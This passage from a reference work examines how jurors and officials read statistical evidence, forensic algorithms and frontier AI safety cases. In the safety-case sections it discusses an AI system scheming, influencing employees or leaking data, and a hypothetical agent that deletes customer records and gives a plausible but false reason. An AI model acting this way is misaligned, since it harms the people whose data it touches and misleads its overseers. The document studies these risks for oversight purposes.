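Counts also help people with medical training. *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, a systematic review, found that health professionals estimated the chance of disease better from natural frequencies, which are counts of people, as in the example of the 1,010 suspects. It also found that they understood likelihood ratios less well than other measures of a test's accuracy, perhaps because they seldom use these ratios.

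In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, 329 participants saw test results expressed both as natural frequencies and as odds with likelihood ratios. They found the odds and likelihood ratios much harder to understand (a median rating of −15, compared with 19 for natural frequencies), but judged the test more accurate in that format (8 compared with −12). Similarly, students ranked a robot as more intelligent when it displayed unlabelled numbers.

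Replacing numbers with words can also lead people to read weak support for a hypothesis as evidence against it. Some forensic guidelines attach labels to ranges of ratios, so that a ratio between 2 and 10, for example, becomes "weak support". In a 2014 experiment by Martire and colleagues, which Morrison and colleagues review, 64% of the people who read that the evidence gave "weak or limited" support to one side treated it as favouring the other, compared with 13% when the support was given as a number. Showing people the whole scale of labels alongside the phrase reduced the error to 32%. People may assume that an expert with stronger evidence would have presented it.

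A system card that reports "limited evidence that the model can help attackers" could mislead readers in the same way. The developer means there is some evidence of danger, but a reader may take the sentence as reassurance.

The wording of a conclusion may matter less in a long document. *Current state*, a review of research on DNA transfer, describes an experiment by Bali and Martire in which people read a whole expert report rather than an extract. The format of the conclusion did not significantly affect readers' assessments, but other features of the report seemed to.

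### Three hundred tests without a failure

A safety case is more likely to contain a test record than a likelihood ratio. Suppose a developer runs 300 tests and the system passes them all. The observed failure rate is zero, but a system that sometimes fails can also get through 300 tests. If it fails with probability p each time, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing all of them is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance at 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that the tests leave reasonably open:

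(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

If a system passes 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1% (roughly 3 divided by the number of tests). A failure rate of 1% means 10,000 failures in a million uses. The real rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 tests can't establish that. A system that failed 1,000 times in a million uses would pass all 300 tests about 74% of the time. To bring the bound down to one failure in a million, the developer would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

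In the five-line cyber case at the start of this reference, the model never reached the right machine in 200 attempts. The upper bound on its success rate is about 1.5%, so an attacker who made 1,000 attempts could expect up to 15 successes at that step, and a single success might be enough.

Readers can misread the 95% in the same way as the likelihood ratio. It means that a system with a failure rate of 1% or more would have failed at least one of the tests with a probability of about 95% or higher. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 1%. To work out the chance that the system is safe, a reader again needs starting odds.

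Suppose an official considers only two possible failure rates for a system, one in 100 and one in 10,000. The system would have a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 tests at the higher rate and a 97% chance at the lower rate, so a clean record is about 20 times as likely at the lower rate. If she thought the two rates equally likely beforehand, she should now be about 95% sure that the lower one is correct. If she had put the odds at 20 to 1 against the lower rate, perhaps because earlier versions kept failing, she should now think the two about equally likely.

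The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question may provide little more evidence than a single test, and attackers look for prompts that work rather than choosing them at random. An official doesn't need to follow the algebra to ask how the developer chose the tests, and the answer may matter more than the bound.

### Putting confidence in figures

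The bound of 1% doesn't include these doubts about the tests. Safety engineers can express the doubts as a separate figure, their confidence in the argument. Barrett and colleagues compare it to the confidence of a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day. If her record shows that such predictions are wrong one time in 20, she can be 95% confident. The claim itself may also contain a probability, for instance that the chance of a cyberattack causing more than a stated amount of damage is below 1%. A developer can therefore make a sweeping claim with low confidence or a modest one with high confidence. A lay reader who looks only at the claim will probably find the sweeping one more reassuring.

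Confidence in an argument falls quickly as the argument gets longer. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of a cyber safety case with seven parts, all of which had to hold. They calculated overall confidence both by multiplying the confidence in each part, which treats the doubts as independent, and by adding up the doubts and subtracting the total from 100%. They found that 95% confidence overall required 99.3% confidence in every part. The other rows of the table apply the same arithmetic to lower figures.

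| Confidence in each of seven parts | Overall, by multiplying | Overall, by adding doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 30% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |

An official who hears that the developer is 95% confident in each of seven steps might conclude that the whole argument is 95% reliable. If the steps are independent and all of them must hold, the figure is about 70%, and it is lower for a complete safety case, which has many more steps. Developers can raise confidence in a claim by supporting it with several separate arguments. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is only 1%. But if both rely on the same test results, one mistake in those results could make both wrong.

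It is harder to decide whether to publish such figures. With a number, a developer could see which doubts matter most and when it had done enough work, and an official could compare one case with another. But outsiders can't reproduce a subjective estimate, and frontier AI has no standards like those for cars and aircraft, which set how much assurance a given level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues found the numbers difficult to justify, although working them out improved the safety case. They also tried having language models play a panel of experts who estimate the probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce but doesn't guarantee that they are right.

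Forensic scientists disagree about whether examiners should assign probabilities by judgement. European guidelines allow it when examiners lack suitable data, but critics object to using such numbers unless someone has tested them against known answers. In one test that Morrison and colleagues cite, handwriting examiners estimated how common certain features were and were off by an average of 20 percentage points. Morrison and colleagues still prefer numbers to words, because a label such as "strong" has no definite meaning beyond the range of numbers assigned to it.

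The critics' objection seems the more serious one for AI. A weather forecaster soon learns whether each prediction was right, so people can check her 95% against her record. People who assess frontier AI safety cases have had few chances to find out how often they are wrong. Until they have had more, an official could reasonably treat "95% confident" as "fairly sure" and ask which step of the safety case the developer doubts most.

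Barrett and colleagues recommend showing confidence to executives in pictures instead of text where possible, but forensic studies give some reason for caution. In Martire and colleagues' experiment, 38% of people shown weak evidence as a cross on an unnumbered line took it as evidence for the other side, far more than when the evidence was given as a number. In two other studies that Morrison and colleagues review, a chart for converting starting probabilities into final ones did not bring people closer to the correct answer. A numbered diagram of an argument is a different kind of picture and might work better.

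### What admitting doubt costs

Developers may worry that readers will trust them less if they publish their doubts, and some evidence supports this. *Certainty & Uncertainty in Reporting Fingerprint Evidence* reports that people gave more weight to a fingerprint when the examiner said he believed or knew the defendant had left it, and less when he offered a weaker conclusion that was easier to justify scientifically. Garrett and colleagues, however, found that a strong match expressed as a probability persuaded people about as well as an outright declaration of a match. An expert with good evidence may therefore be nearly as persuasive without claiming certainty.

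Giving evidence less weight is also different from trusting the expert less. If the examiner never had grounds to claim certainty, jurors are right to give his cautious version less weight.

How a developer admits uncertainty probably matters too. A developer could write that the failure rate is between 0 and 1%, or only that some uncertainty remains about it. Readers of the second statement have to guess how high the rate could be, and the results on "weak support" suggest that they may guess badly. That evidence is indirect, because those experiments varied how people heard about weak evidence and did not compare the same finding with and without a stated margin of error.

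Even if candour reduces trust only slightly, it could put an honest developer at a disadvantage against a competitor who simply announces that its system passed every test. A regulator could remove much of that disadvantage by requiring both to publish how many tests they ran, how they chose them and the upper bound on the failure rate.

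## How jurors weigh testimony about an algorithm

Jurors usually hear an expert's figures from a witness, listen to a lawyer attack them, and then argue about them with other jurors. Each of these steps could correct a mistake or make it worse. Most experiments leave out at least one step, including the experiment closest to testimony about an AI system, which concerned a program for comparing bullets.

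### A score for two bullets

A gun barrel scratches the bullets that pass through it. Firearms examiners look at two bullets under a microscope and judge by eye whether the scratches are similar enough for one gun to have fired both. The program compares three-dimensional scans of the bullets. It reduces each scratched surface to a profile, and a machine-learning model scores the similarity of two profiles from 0 to 1. Scores near 1 suggest that the same gun fired both bullets.

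Rogers and Vanderplas studied how jurors might respond to such a score by having 591 Americans read testimony about an attempted robbery. They analysed the answers of the 569 who passed both attention checks. The only evidence against the defendant, Richard Cole, was a comparison between a bullet from the crime scene and a gun police found during a traffic stop.

The researchers made 12 versions of the transcript by varying the examiner's conclusion (match, no match or inconclusive), whether the testimony included the program, and whether it included pictures. In the versions with the program, the examiner also gave its score, which always supported the examiner's conclusion, and one of the program's developers explained how it worked and what its limits were.

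Verdicts followed the examiner's conclusion. When the examiner ruled out a match, 5% of participants convicted Cole (10 of 196), compared with 7% (13 of 191) when the examiner could not decide and 62% (112 of 182) when the examiner declared a match. Participants who acquitted Cole despite a match gave, on average, a 76% chance that the gun had fired the shot and a 60% chance that Cole had committed the crime, presumably because somebody else could have used the gun. The researchers had feared that people would mistake the program's score for the probability of guilt, but found no sign that they did.

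Adding the program had no visible effect on how credible people found the examiner, or on how reliable and scientific they found the evidence. But people felt they understood the program less well than the examiner's comparison. Among the 259 who read about both, 81% rated their understanding of the comparison at 4 or 5 out of 5, and 61% rated their understanding of the program that highly. Rogers and Vanderplas suggest that mathematical-sounding terms may have put people off. The study did not test what participants actually understood.

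### Ratings with no room at the top

Participants' ratings were too high to show that the program made no difference to jurors' trust. For the reliability of the examiner's comparison, 89% of participants (508 of 569) chose one of the top two categories out of seven. For the examiner's credibility, 94% did. A juror who already rates the evidence "extremely reliable" can't report more trust, even if the program impresses her. Rogers and Vanderplas compare this to an exam with a class average of 95, which can't separate students who know the subject very well from those who have only partly mastered it.

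Because the ratings were crowded near the top of the scale, they could hide a rise in trust more easily than a fall. They had plenty of room to drop, and probably would have if the program had badly shaken people's faith in the evidence. There was at most a hint of this. People who read about the program were slightly less likely to call firearms evidence in general "extremely reliable" and slightly more likely to call it "moderately reliable".

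Participants also estimated the probability that Cole was guilty, and these estimates could vary more than the verdicts. The program made little difference to them either, which is better evidence than the verdicts that it had little effect. But only 75 of the 182 people who read about a match also read about the program. With groups of that size, conviction rates would have to differ by about 14 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation, and a smaller difference could still matter a great deal to a defendant.

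The program also never disagreed with the examiner, so the experiment can't show what jurors do when a person and a program reach different conclusions, or when they have only the program's output. An interpretability researcher might well be the only witness who can testify about what happened inside a chatbot.

The ratings may have clustered because the transcript gave people little reason to doubt. Rogers and Vanderplas propose adding the error rates of firearms examiners, past wrongful convictions and a judge's instructions to the transcript. They also note that participants may not have known which side each witness was testifying for. They planned a follow-up comparing other ways of asking the question, such as probabilities and bets. A bet has an advantage over a seven-point scale because someone who is already fairly sure can still raise her stake.

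### What defence lawyers see

Public defenders, who represent Americans too poor to hire a lawyer, say that jurors trust software far too easily. Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 13 public defenders and four specialists who help them for *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*. The interviews covered facial recognition, gunshot detectors, programs that interpret mixed DNA samples and similar tools.

Several interviewees said that jurors and judges think of machines as objective. One lawyer said people reason that a machine has no feelings and so must make reliable decisions. Others blamed television crime dramas for jurors' faith in DNA evidence. That faith extends to software that analyzes mixed samples, although experts dispute the software's reliability far more than that of a test on a good sample from one person. One interviewee expected jurors who hear a likelihood ratio of 800 octillion to take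 it as certainty.

The claim that jurors treat an astronomical figure as proof is hard to square with the experiments on likelihood ratios, in which people mostly gave the number far too little weight. It may still be true of real jurors, but the interviews can't establish it. The experiments measured what people did with the number, whereas a lawyer sees only the verdict, which also depends on everything else the jury heard. Lawyers also have good reason to remember the cases in which jurors ignored their arguments. Jin and Salehi spoke to no jurors or judges, and they warn against treating their participants as typical of defenders across the country.

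The lawyers are much more reliable about what they experienced directly. Software companies refused to show them how their products worked, calling the details trade secrets. Forensic laboratories ran the DNA software on the prosecution's theory of the crime and did not try alternatives that might have helped the defendant. One interviewee asked a company for its bug reports and learned that it had none. When lawyers came close to a serious challenge, the prosecution or the company often withdrew the evidence, or the prosecution offered a better plea deal. The lawyers usually accepted because their duty was to the client, and the software went unexamined.

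These withdrawals could make jurors look less critical than they are. If evidence tends to be withdrawn when the defence finds a serious problem, the software that reaches a jury will often be software nobody has effectively challenged. A juror who accepts it may have heard no good reason to doubt it, like the people who read about Cole's gun.

Software can influence a case without the jurors hearing about it. Police may run a photograph through a facial recognition system, pick a face from the results and show it to a witness alongside five others. If the witness picks that person, the jury hears about the witness's identification but not about the software. The prosecution can say that the software supplied only a lead, so the defence gets no hearing on whether the software was reliable. Even a clear explanation of such a system would not help jurors, because nobody would present it to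 them.

### Judging the witness

Jurors who can't assess a method can still assess the person describing it. In *The Message or the Messenger*, Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025) report three studies with 1,853 mock jurors. Participants read about a patrol officer accused of murdering a student. An expert testified that DNA on the student's car door handle was the officer's. The researchers varied the expert's education, sex and contact with the evidence, and in the third study also how well the expert explained the DNA analysis. In all three studies, participants rated how satisfying they found the explanation, from 1 to 7.

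| What differed | Perceived expertise | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate instead of a bachelor's degree (all three studies) | Higher general expertise in all three | No detectable effect |
| Closer contact with the evidence (first two studies) | Higher expertise on this case in the second | More guilty votes in the first study only |
| Woman instead of a man (last two studies) | Higher expertise on this case in the second | No detectable effect |
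| Clearer, more confident explanation (third study) | Higher general expertise | No detectable effect |
| Juror's own satisfaction with the explanation (all three studies) | Higher in all three | More guilty votes in all three |

Participants thought that an expert with a doctorate knew more about the field, and that a technician who had collected the DNA knew more about the case than a supervisor who had read the report. But neither impression reliably changed their verdicts. Only satisfaction with the explanation predicted verdicts in all three studies, where each extra point multiplied the odds of a guilty vote by 1.88, 1.53 and 1.44 respectively. For a juror who would otherwise be equally likely to vote either way, that raises the chance of a guilty vote from 50% to between 59% and 65%.

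Gittings and colleagues sensibly conclude that lawyers should hire experts who explain things well. However, participants' satisfaction with an expert may partly result from their verdict. The researchers asked for the verdict before the ratings, so a participant who had just voted guilty had a reason to think well of the expert who supported that verdict.

The third study could have settled whether a better explanation changes verdicts, because the researchers randomly assigned people to a better or a worse one. Both versions had the same content and almost the same length, but in the worse one the expert spoke hesitantly and said "like" a lot. Average satisfaction was 5.67 with the worse version and 6.06 with the better one. The better version also made the expert seem more knowledgeable, but it had no detectable effect on verdicts.

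Gittings and colleagues did find an indirect effect. The better explanation raised perceived expertise, and people who perceived more expertise were more likely to vote guilty. Random assignment supports the claim that the explanation raised perceived expertise. The link between perceived expertise and verdicts is a correlation, and the order of the questions makes it as hard to interpret as the link with satisfaction. The researchers think a bigger contrast between the explanations would have changed more verdicts. They may be right, since even the worse version scored near the top of the scale.

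The DNA analysis was the same in every version, so the studies can't show whether a fluent expert could hide a flawed method. The experiments on jargon give some reason to worry, because they found that jargon can make people more satisfied with an explanation even when it adds no information. A polished witness would therefore help a developer's lawyers most if the developer's safety case was weak.

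A witness's education might also matter more for AI than it did here. Gittings and colleagues cite earlier research in which jurors relied more on an expert's credentials as the science became more complex. Most people have heard of DNA testing, but a juror who has no idea what it means to switch off a feature in a neural network may well rely on the witness's doctorate or past job at a famous laboratory.

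### Twelve people and one explanation

People decided alone in all of these experiments, whereas real jurors decide together, though they may all lack the expert's knowledge. In 1901 the judge Learned Hand asked how a jury could choose between two experts when it needed them because it lacked that knowledge. Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, reviews the research since then and is more optimistic.

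Some of the best evidence comes from a study of real trials by Shari Diamond and colleagues, who had video recordings of the deliberations of 50 civil juries in Arizona, where jurors may put questions to witnesses. The jurors asked experts 257 questions. Only 5.8% concerned the experts' credentials or experience, while a third concerned causes and others probed the basis for the experts' conclusions. During deliberations, jurors who understood the evidence better helped the rest and tended to have the most influence. These jurors don't seem to have judged witnesses mainly by their manner, though asking a good question doesn't guarantee that a juror understands the answer.

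Other researchers asked judges how they would have decided the cases that juries had just heard. In a classic study, judge and jury agreed in 78% of both criminal and civil trials. They disagreed no more often when the evidence was complex, which Hans takes as a sign that confusion is not the main cause of disagreement. This is less reassuring for evidence about AI because, as Hans acknowledges, judges may know no more science than jurors do. One study she cites found that only about 7% of American federal judges had majored in science or technology. A judge and jury who both misunderstand a chart of a model's internal activity could agree on the wrong verdict.

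Hans and her colleagues showed mock jurors an hour-long trial in which two experts disagreed about mitochondrial DNA from hairs in a suspect's sweatshirt. They tested the jurors' knowledge of the science before and after deliberation. Jurors with less formal education understood less to begin with and gained the most from the discussion. Jurors who had a notebook containing the experts' slides and a glossary, or a checklist for working through the evidence, did better. Taking notes and asking questions made no difference, perhaps because the trial was so short.

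In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) gave 43 people with little or no technical knowledge 36 short explanations of an Austrian algorithm that predicts whether job-seekers will find work. The participants completed tasks about the algorithm and decided whether the employment agency should use it. Twelve worked alone, and the others in groups of three to five. The groups built a shared understanding and came up with arguments on both sides, but the people working alone studied the explanations more closely and did better on the tasks.

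The two results may be compatible. Schmude and colleagues' groups read the explanations together, so some members may have let others do the reading. Hans's mock jurors each watched the whole trial before discussing it, as real jurors do, and the researchers compared what they knew before and after the discussion. People may learn most by studying an explanation alone and then discussing it, though 43 interviewees and a comparison between two very different studies aren't enough to establish this. A court could act on the idea by giving each juror a copy of an interpretability report to read before deliberations.

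Discussion is risky when the most influential juror is wrong. In Xuan and colleagues' study of AI explanations, people who missed what an explanation left open were more confident than those who noticed. A juror like that could easily persuade the others that a chart of one decision describes how the whole system works. The Arizona recordings suggest that jurors who understand more usually have more influence, but those jurors could compare their ideas with familiar things such as injuries and accidents. Jurors may find it much harder to tell who among them understands a neural network.

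Jurors' attitudes can also interfere with how they weigh evidence. In the mitochondrial DNA study, people who worried more about the dangers of science were less accurate about the evidence, while those enthusiastic about its promise were no more accurate than anyone else. Hans also describes a well-known experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study finding that it deters murder and another finding that it doesn't. Each side found the study it agreed with more convincing, and the two sides ended up further apart. When two experts disagree, jurors who already fear or admire AI companies might likewise be more convinced by the one they agree with.

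### Cross-examination and rival experts

Jurors can share what they know, but that doesn't help when none of them knows a relevant fact. Hans describes an asbestos case in which the plaintiffs' expert testified that their lung disease gets steadily worse. The disease varies a good deal, but the defence called nobody to say so, and the jury awarded damages as if every plaintiff would become as ill as the worst affected. The legal scholar Richard Lempert studied this trial and 12 other complex ones. He judged only two of the 13 verdicts hard to defend, and blamed the lawyers and a confusing verdict form more than the jurors.

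Hearing an opposing expert doesn't always help jurors judge the quality of research. Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera had mock jurors read testimony from a defence expert whose research was either good or poor. Some jurors also heard an expert from the other side. The jurors could tell good research from poor to some extent, but hearing the second expert didn't make them any better at it. It made them more sceptical of the defence expert even when the research was good.

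An opposing expert can make jurors more skeptical without improving calibrated acceptance, the difference between how often they accept sound testimony and how often they accept flawed testimony. Suppose jurors accept 80% of sound testimony and 50% of flawed testimony. If an opposing expert lowers those figures to 60% and 30%, jurors will reject more testimony of both kinds, but the difference will still be 30 points. Cross-examination may have the same weakness. In a 1999 experiment by Kovera and others, it didn't make university students more sensitive to the quality of an expert's research.

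Later studies found that opposing experts can have a strong effect, depending on what they say. In an experiment by Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett, a defence expert cancelled out the prosecution's fingerprint evidence by testifying that the print was too poor to judge, or that it ruled out the defendant. An expert who spoke about the method in general and its substantial error rates was less effective. In a later study by Garrett and others, however, a witness who described research on the limits of firearms examination reduced the influence of the prosecution's examiner. People may trust fingerprints more than bullet comparisons, which would make general criticism of fingerprints less persuasive, but this is a guess because the two experiments differed in other ways.

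Both experiments measured how much influence the evidence lost, not whether it should have lost any. A challenge helps jurors tell sound evidence from flawed evidence only if it would fail against sound evidence. An expert can testify that interpretability methods often go wrong no matter how careful the report is. But suppose she testifies that the chatbot's false answers fell just as much when she switched off an unrelated feature as when the other side switched off the one they call "deception". She could not truthfully say that about a sound report, so jurors have a good reason to give this one less weight.

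She needs access to the model to run that test, and the developer may refuse to give it. Jin and Salehi's interviewees had the same trouble getting access to forensic software. They also struggled to find experts, because many of the people who understood the software worked for the government or the companies that sold it. Some courts paid experts only at the end of a case, and few experts were willing to wait. A person suing an AI company could face a similar shortage of experts.

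Hans lists several changes that courts could make without giving anyone access to a model. Opposing experts could testify one after the other, so that jurors can compare them while both are fresh, instead of days or weeks apart. Jurors could also receive a neutral tutorial before the testimony begins, as judges in patent cases often do. The Federal Judicial Center, the research body of the American federal courts, made a video about patents, and a small study found that it greatly increased viewers' knowledge, though some patent lawyers objected that it favoured one side. A neutral introduction to how language models work would probably be at least as contentious when the developer is a party to the case.

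### What the judge lets in

In American federal courts, a judge may have to decide under Rule 702 whether an expert's testimony is reliable enough for jurors to hear. LexBlog's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026) lists four conditions. The testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply those methods to the facts of the case.

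An interpretability researcher could meet some of these conditions more easily than others. Her testimony might clearly help a jury that has to decide why a chatbot gave dangerous advice. She would ideally show that her method is reliable by presenting results from models whose workings were already known, so that the judge could see how often the method was right. She would also have to connect the method to the case. An experiment on the Colosseum and the Eiffel Tower may show that swapping internal states works in general, but it does not explain why this chatbot told this customer to mix two cleaning products.

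The protection depends on the judge. Several of Jin and Salehi's interviewees said judges had admitted software for mixed DNA samples because they assumed it was as reliable as ordinary DNA testing. Some thought judges too deferential to the police and prosecutors who used the software. These are the views of lawyers who had lost arguments in front of those judges, but the mistake they describe is plausible. A judge could similarly admit a weak interpretability report because another court had accepted a different method with the same name.

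Rule 702 applies only to experts, so a party could have an ordinary witness report an AI system's output. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces the abstract of an article in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. He considers the existing rules mostly adequate when an expert relies on an AI tool, because the expert has to show that the tool is reliable.

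According to Law360, a proposed Rule 707 would extend Rule 702's four conditions for admission to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. It would apply only if Rule 702 would cover the same evidence from a human witness. The output of basic scientific instruments, such as thermometers, would be exempt.

The proposal quickly met objections. The public comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafted the proposal, held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group, argued that "machine-generated" was so vague that it could cover a computer printout. The criminal defence lawyers' association NACDL (2026) asked the committee to pause and consider the rule's effects on people's lives and liberty before adopting it. The committee's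 papers for a January hearing included an objection that judges would have to translate conditions written for human experts into the language of models and algorithms (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). An expert can explain under questioning how she applied a method to the facts, but it isn't obvious what the equivalent would be for a program.

In May 2026 the committee discussed these comments and did not advance the rule. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (the firm's copy of the LexBlog article) reports that the committee's parent body sent the proposal back in June for revision and further study. The committee had not yet dropped the rule, although Bellin writes that it did not survive the comment period. On 15 October the committee heard from a panel of experts. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that they struggled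 to say where "AI-generated" output ends and the ordinary use of software begins. By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the whole project on AI rules, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

Whether Rule 707 is adopted makes little difference to an interpretability report that an expert presents, because Rule 702 already covers the expert's testimony. It matters more for the explanations that AI systems give of their own behavior. Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's customer records. An employee asks why, and the agent replies that a manager told it to. If the company sues the developer, the developer may want the employee to read that reply to the jury.

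The reply is easy to understand but may be completely wrong, since a language model can produce a plausible reason unrelated to what caused its action. In Sergeeva and colleagues' experiment, plausible reasons from an AI made people more likely to accept wrong answers. Without a rule like 707, a judge would have to decide under more general rules whether jurors should hear the reply. If jurors heard it, the company's lawyers could ask the agent the same question 20 times and read out all the answers. If the agent blamed the manager in 11 of them and a software update in the other nine, jurors could tell without an expert that the first reply was weak evidence.

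## How officials read safety cases

An official who receives a safety case usually has no opposing expert to point out its weak steps. She can ask the developer for more documents, but she first has to notice that something is missing. If she approves the system and it harms somebody, she will have to explain why she thought it was safe.

A complete safety case doesn't show that an official who read it understood it. It used to be fair evidence that its writers understood the system, because they could hardly have written it without working through the argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, an August 2026 paper by Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and four colleagues, gives two reasons to doubt that this is still true. Developers are in a hurry, which leaves less time for scrutiny, and language models can produce coherent documents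 that nobody has understood.

This idea of understanding comes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. In her view, someone who understands a subject accepts a connected body of information that is based on fact and responsive to evidence, and can draw new conclusions from it. An official who can only repeat the developer's conclusions would lack that last ability.

### What an official has to understand

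The researchers argue that a decision-maker has to understand four things:

- the safety justification, which consists of the claims, the argument and the evidence;
- the system in its context, meaning the model together with the people, tools and networks around it;
- the decision, including what approval would allow and what would follow if it were a mistake;
- the reasons for making this decision and not a different one.

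In the five-line cyber case at the start of this reference, the justification includes the inference that the model cannot copy the records because it failed to reach the right machine. The context includes the real company networks that the replica stands for. The reasons for choosing this decision are easy to overlook, and a mistake there can make the rest useless. Suppose the developer asks the official to approve the model for everyone or for nobody. She may choose correctly between those options but never consider a release to a hundred vetted customers, which might have kept most of the benefit with much less risk.

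The developer's experts present their side in what the paper calls an Understanding Basis. They start from the safety case and add reasons to think it provides enough understanding for this particular decision. They check that the argument is coherent, trace each claim back to evidence, and compare the case with outside sources. For the cyber case, they would have to say who made the 200 attempts and explain any conflict with other tests of the same model.

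They also list the "felicitous falsehoods", Elgin's term for simplifications that are untrue but close enough to the truth to be useful. The replica network is one, because no real company has exactly that network. The test is informative only if the differences don't affect the attack. An official with no technical training can ask which parts of a case are simplifications like this and how the developer knows they are harmless.

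A safety case can also be suspiciously coherent. The researchers suggest asking whether the writers left out awkward facts, played down disagreements between experts, or made the argument work only by narrowing the definition of the system.

### What she should be able to do

The official writes the second document, the Personal Understanding Statement, herself. In it, she claims to understand enough to make the decision and supports the claim by demonstrating five abilities for each of the four things on the list. The table gives one test of each ability, from a set the researchers devised for an imaginary robotics company.

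| Ability | What the decision-maker does | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Writes a page about the system and its risks for a production-line worker | A non-specialist can answer basic questions after reading it, and it contains no misleading simplifications |
| Reason | Closes the safety case and reconstructs how bad computer code could lead to harm | Her account matches the case, and she can defend anything she added |
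| Predict | Says which claims would weaken after six changes that an expert has kept secret | At least five predictions are correct or well reasoned |
| Challenge | Looks for two or three errors that an expert has planted, without knowing how many there are | She finds and explains all of them |
| Revise | States what evidence would reverse her recommendation | Each condition is concrete, measurable and relevant to an important claim |

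The researchers suspect that prediction will be especially important. It is hard to fake, because a reader who can summarize a case fluently may still not know what would follow from a different test result. The search for planted errors comes closest to measuring calibrated acceptance, since it gives the reader something flawed to reject. However, it doesn't penalize well-argued false alarms, so a reader could pass by objecting cleverly to every paragraph. To catch such a reader, an examiner would also have to give her a sound document.

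The reader's statement lists what she has not fully understood. For each item, she records how well she understands it and whether her decision depends on it. One participant in the researchers' trial knew only what role the AI model's internal architecture played, but judged that the decision didn't depend on the details, so the gap did not need filling. Another had no idea where the safety case's target probability of 1 in 10,000 came from, and the decision did depend on that. A reader in this position has to fill the gap, find good grounds for relying on someone else, or decline to decide. The participant was not at fault, because the case didn't show how the figure was derived, as the team noted in its own list of objections.

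### When she can rely on somebody else

No official can reconstruct every part of a long safety case, and the method doesn't require her to. She may rely on other people's understanding of a part if she knows what that part does in the argument and can give defensible reasons for trusting the people who produced it. The researchers call this warranted deference. She has to mark each instance, so that anyone who reviews her decision can see which parts she took on trust.

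For example, the case assumes that the replica network resembles a real one. An official who knows nothing about network security could reasonably defer to the outside testers on this if she knew that they had built networks for real companies and that the developer had no say in what they published. She should also be able to say that the case would fail if they were wrong. She can't yet justify relying on the testers if she knows only that they are well regarded.

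A decision-maker's grounds for trusting experts can be weak. Under the method, they come from the Understanding Basis, which those same experts may have produced. Deference can also form a chain in which a chief executive relies on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on safety engineers. The researchers leave open how the chief executive could show that such a chain is sound. In one test question, they ask what a decision-maker would do on learning that the technical team had not adequately understood a risk either. For one measure in their own trial, they concluded that deference could not help because the measure was so new that nobody had any established practice with it.

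### A trial by role-play

In the trial, a team of four spent 12 weeks playing both the experts who write an Understanding Basis and the decision-makers who rely on it. Their imaginary company, RobotCorp, makes robots that work beside people in places such as car factories. Its chief executive wants to use an AI coding agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software faster. The team had to consider both ordinary mistakes and scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims of its own.

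They first examined whether RobotCorp could reuse a safety case about scheming that Google DeepMind had published, and decided it could not. The main claim covered only use inside Google, and it ruled out only severe harm, which earlier reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion. RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. An official who read only that scheming could not cause severe harm would have missed both limits.

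The team then narrowed the proposed use, collected objections and compared its case with a British report on insider threats. Through the comparison, the team found dangers missing from the case, such as an AI system influencing employees or giving an outsider access to the company's data. By the end, the team had changed RobotCorp's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more safety work and evidence.

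The researchers present these changes as their main result because they believe checking for understanding improved both the decision and the system. That is plausible, but members of the same small group both applied the method and judged it. Nobody worked on RobotCorp's problem without the method for comparison, so an ordinary careful review might have led to the same changes.

The team did not try the tests of understanding on any decision-makers. Each team member drafted a statement about only one of the four things a real decision-maker would need to cover, and one of the tests of revision was still blank. The trial therefore can't show that people who pass the tests make better decisions, or even that busy officials could pass them.

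Marking would also be a problem. The team planned to mark some answers themselves or by agreement within the group. Other tests require an expert who knows the safety case well enough to plant a believable error in it. Unless a regulator employed one, the expert might have to come from the developer, which would then be helping to test the official who regulates it.

During the exercise, team members had to admit that they still didn't understand parts of a case they had helped to build. One became wary because the argument seemed so complete, and said that a well-built argument can make people feel they understand it before they do. If people who have spent weeks on a safety case can feel this way, an official who has spent an afternoon on one should probably distrust the feeling.

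### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

Developers write safety cases to show that their systems are safe. Critics object that this invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and to interpret other evidence in its favour. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes the engineer Nancy Leveson as probably the most prominent of these critics.

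The standard example is a British Nimrod military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave wrote in his 2009 review that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". MIT's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* reports that the review blamed the use of safety cases for a culture of "paper safety", in which people put producing documents ahead of real safety. But Haddon-Cave also wrote that safety cases should be about managing risk instead of assuming safety, which sounds more like advice on using them properly than a call to abandon them.

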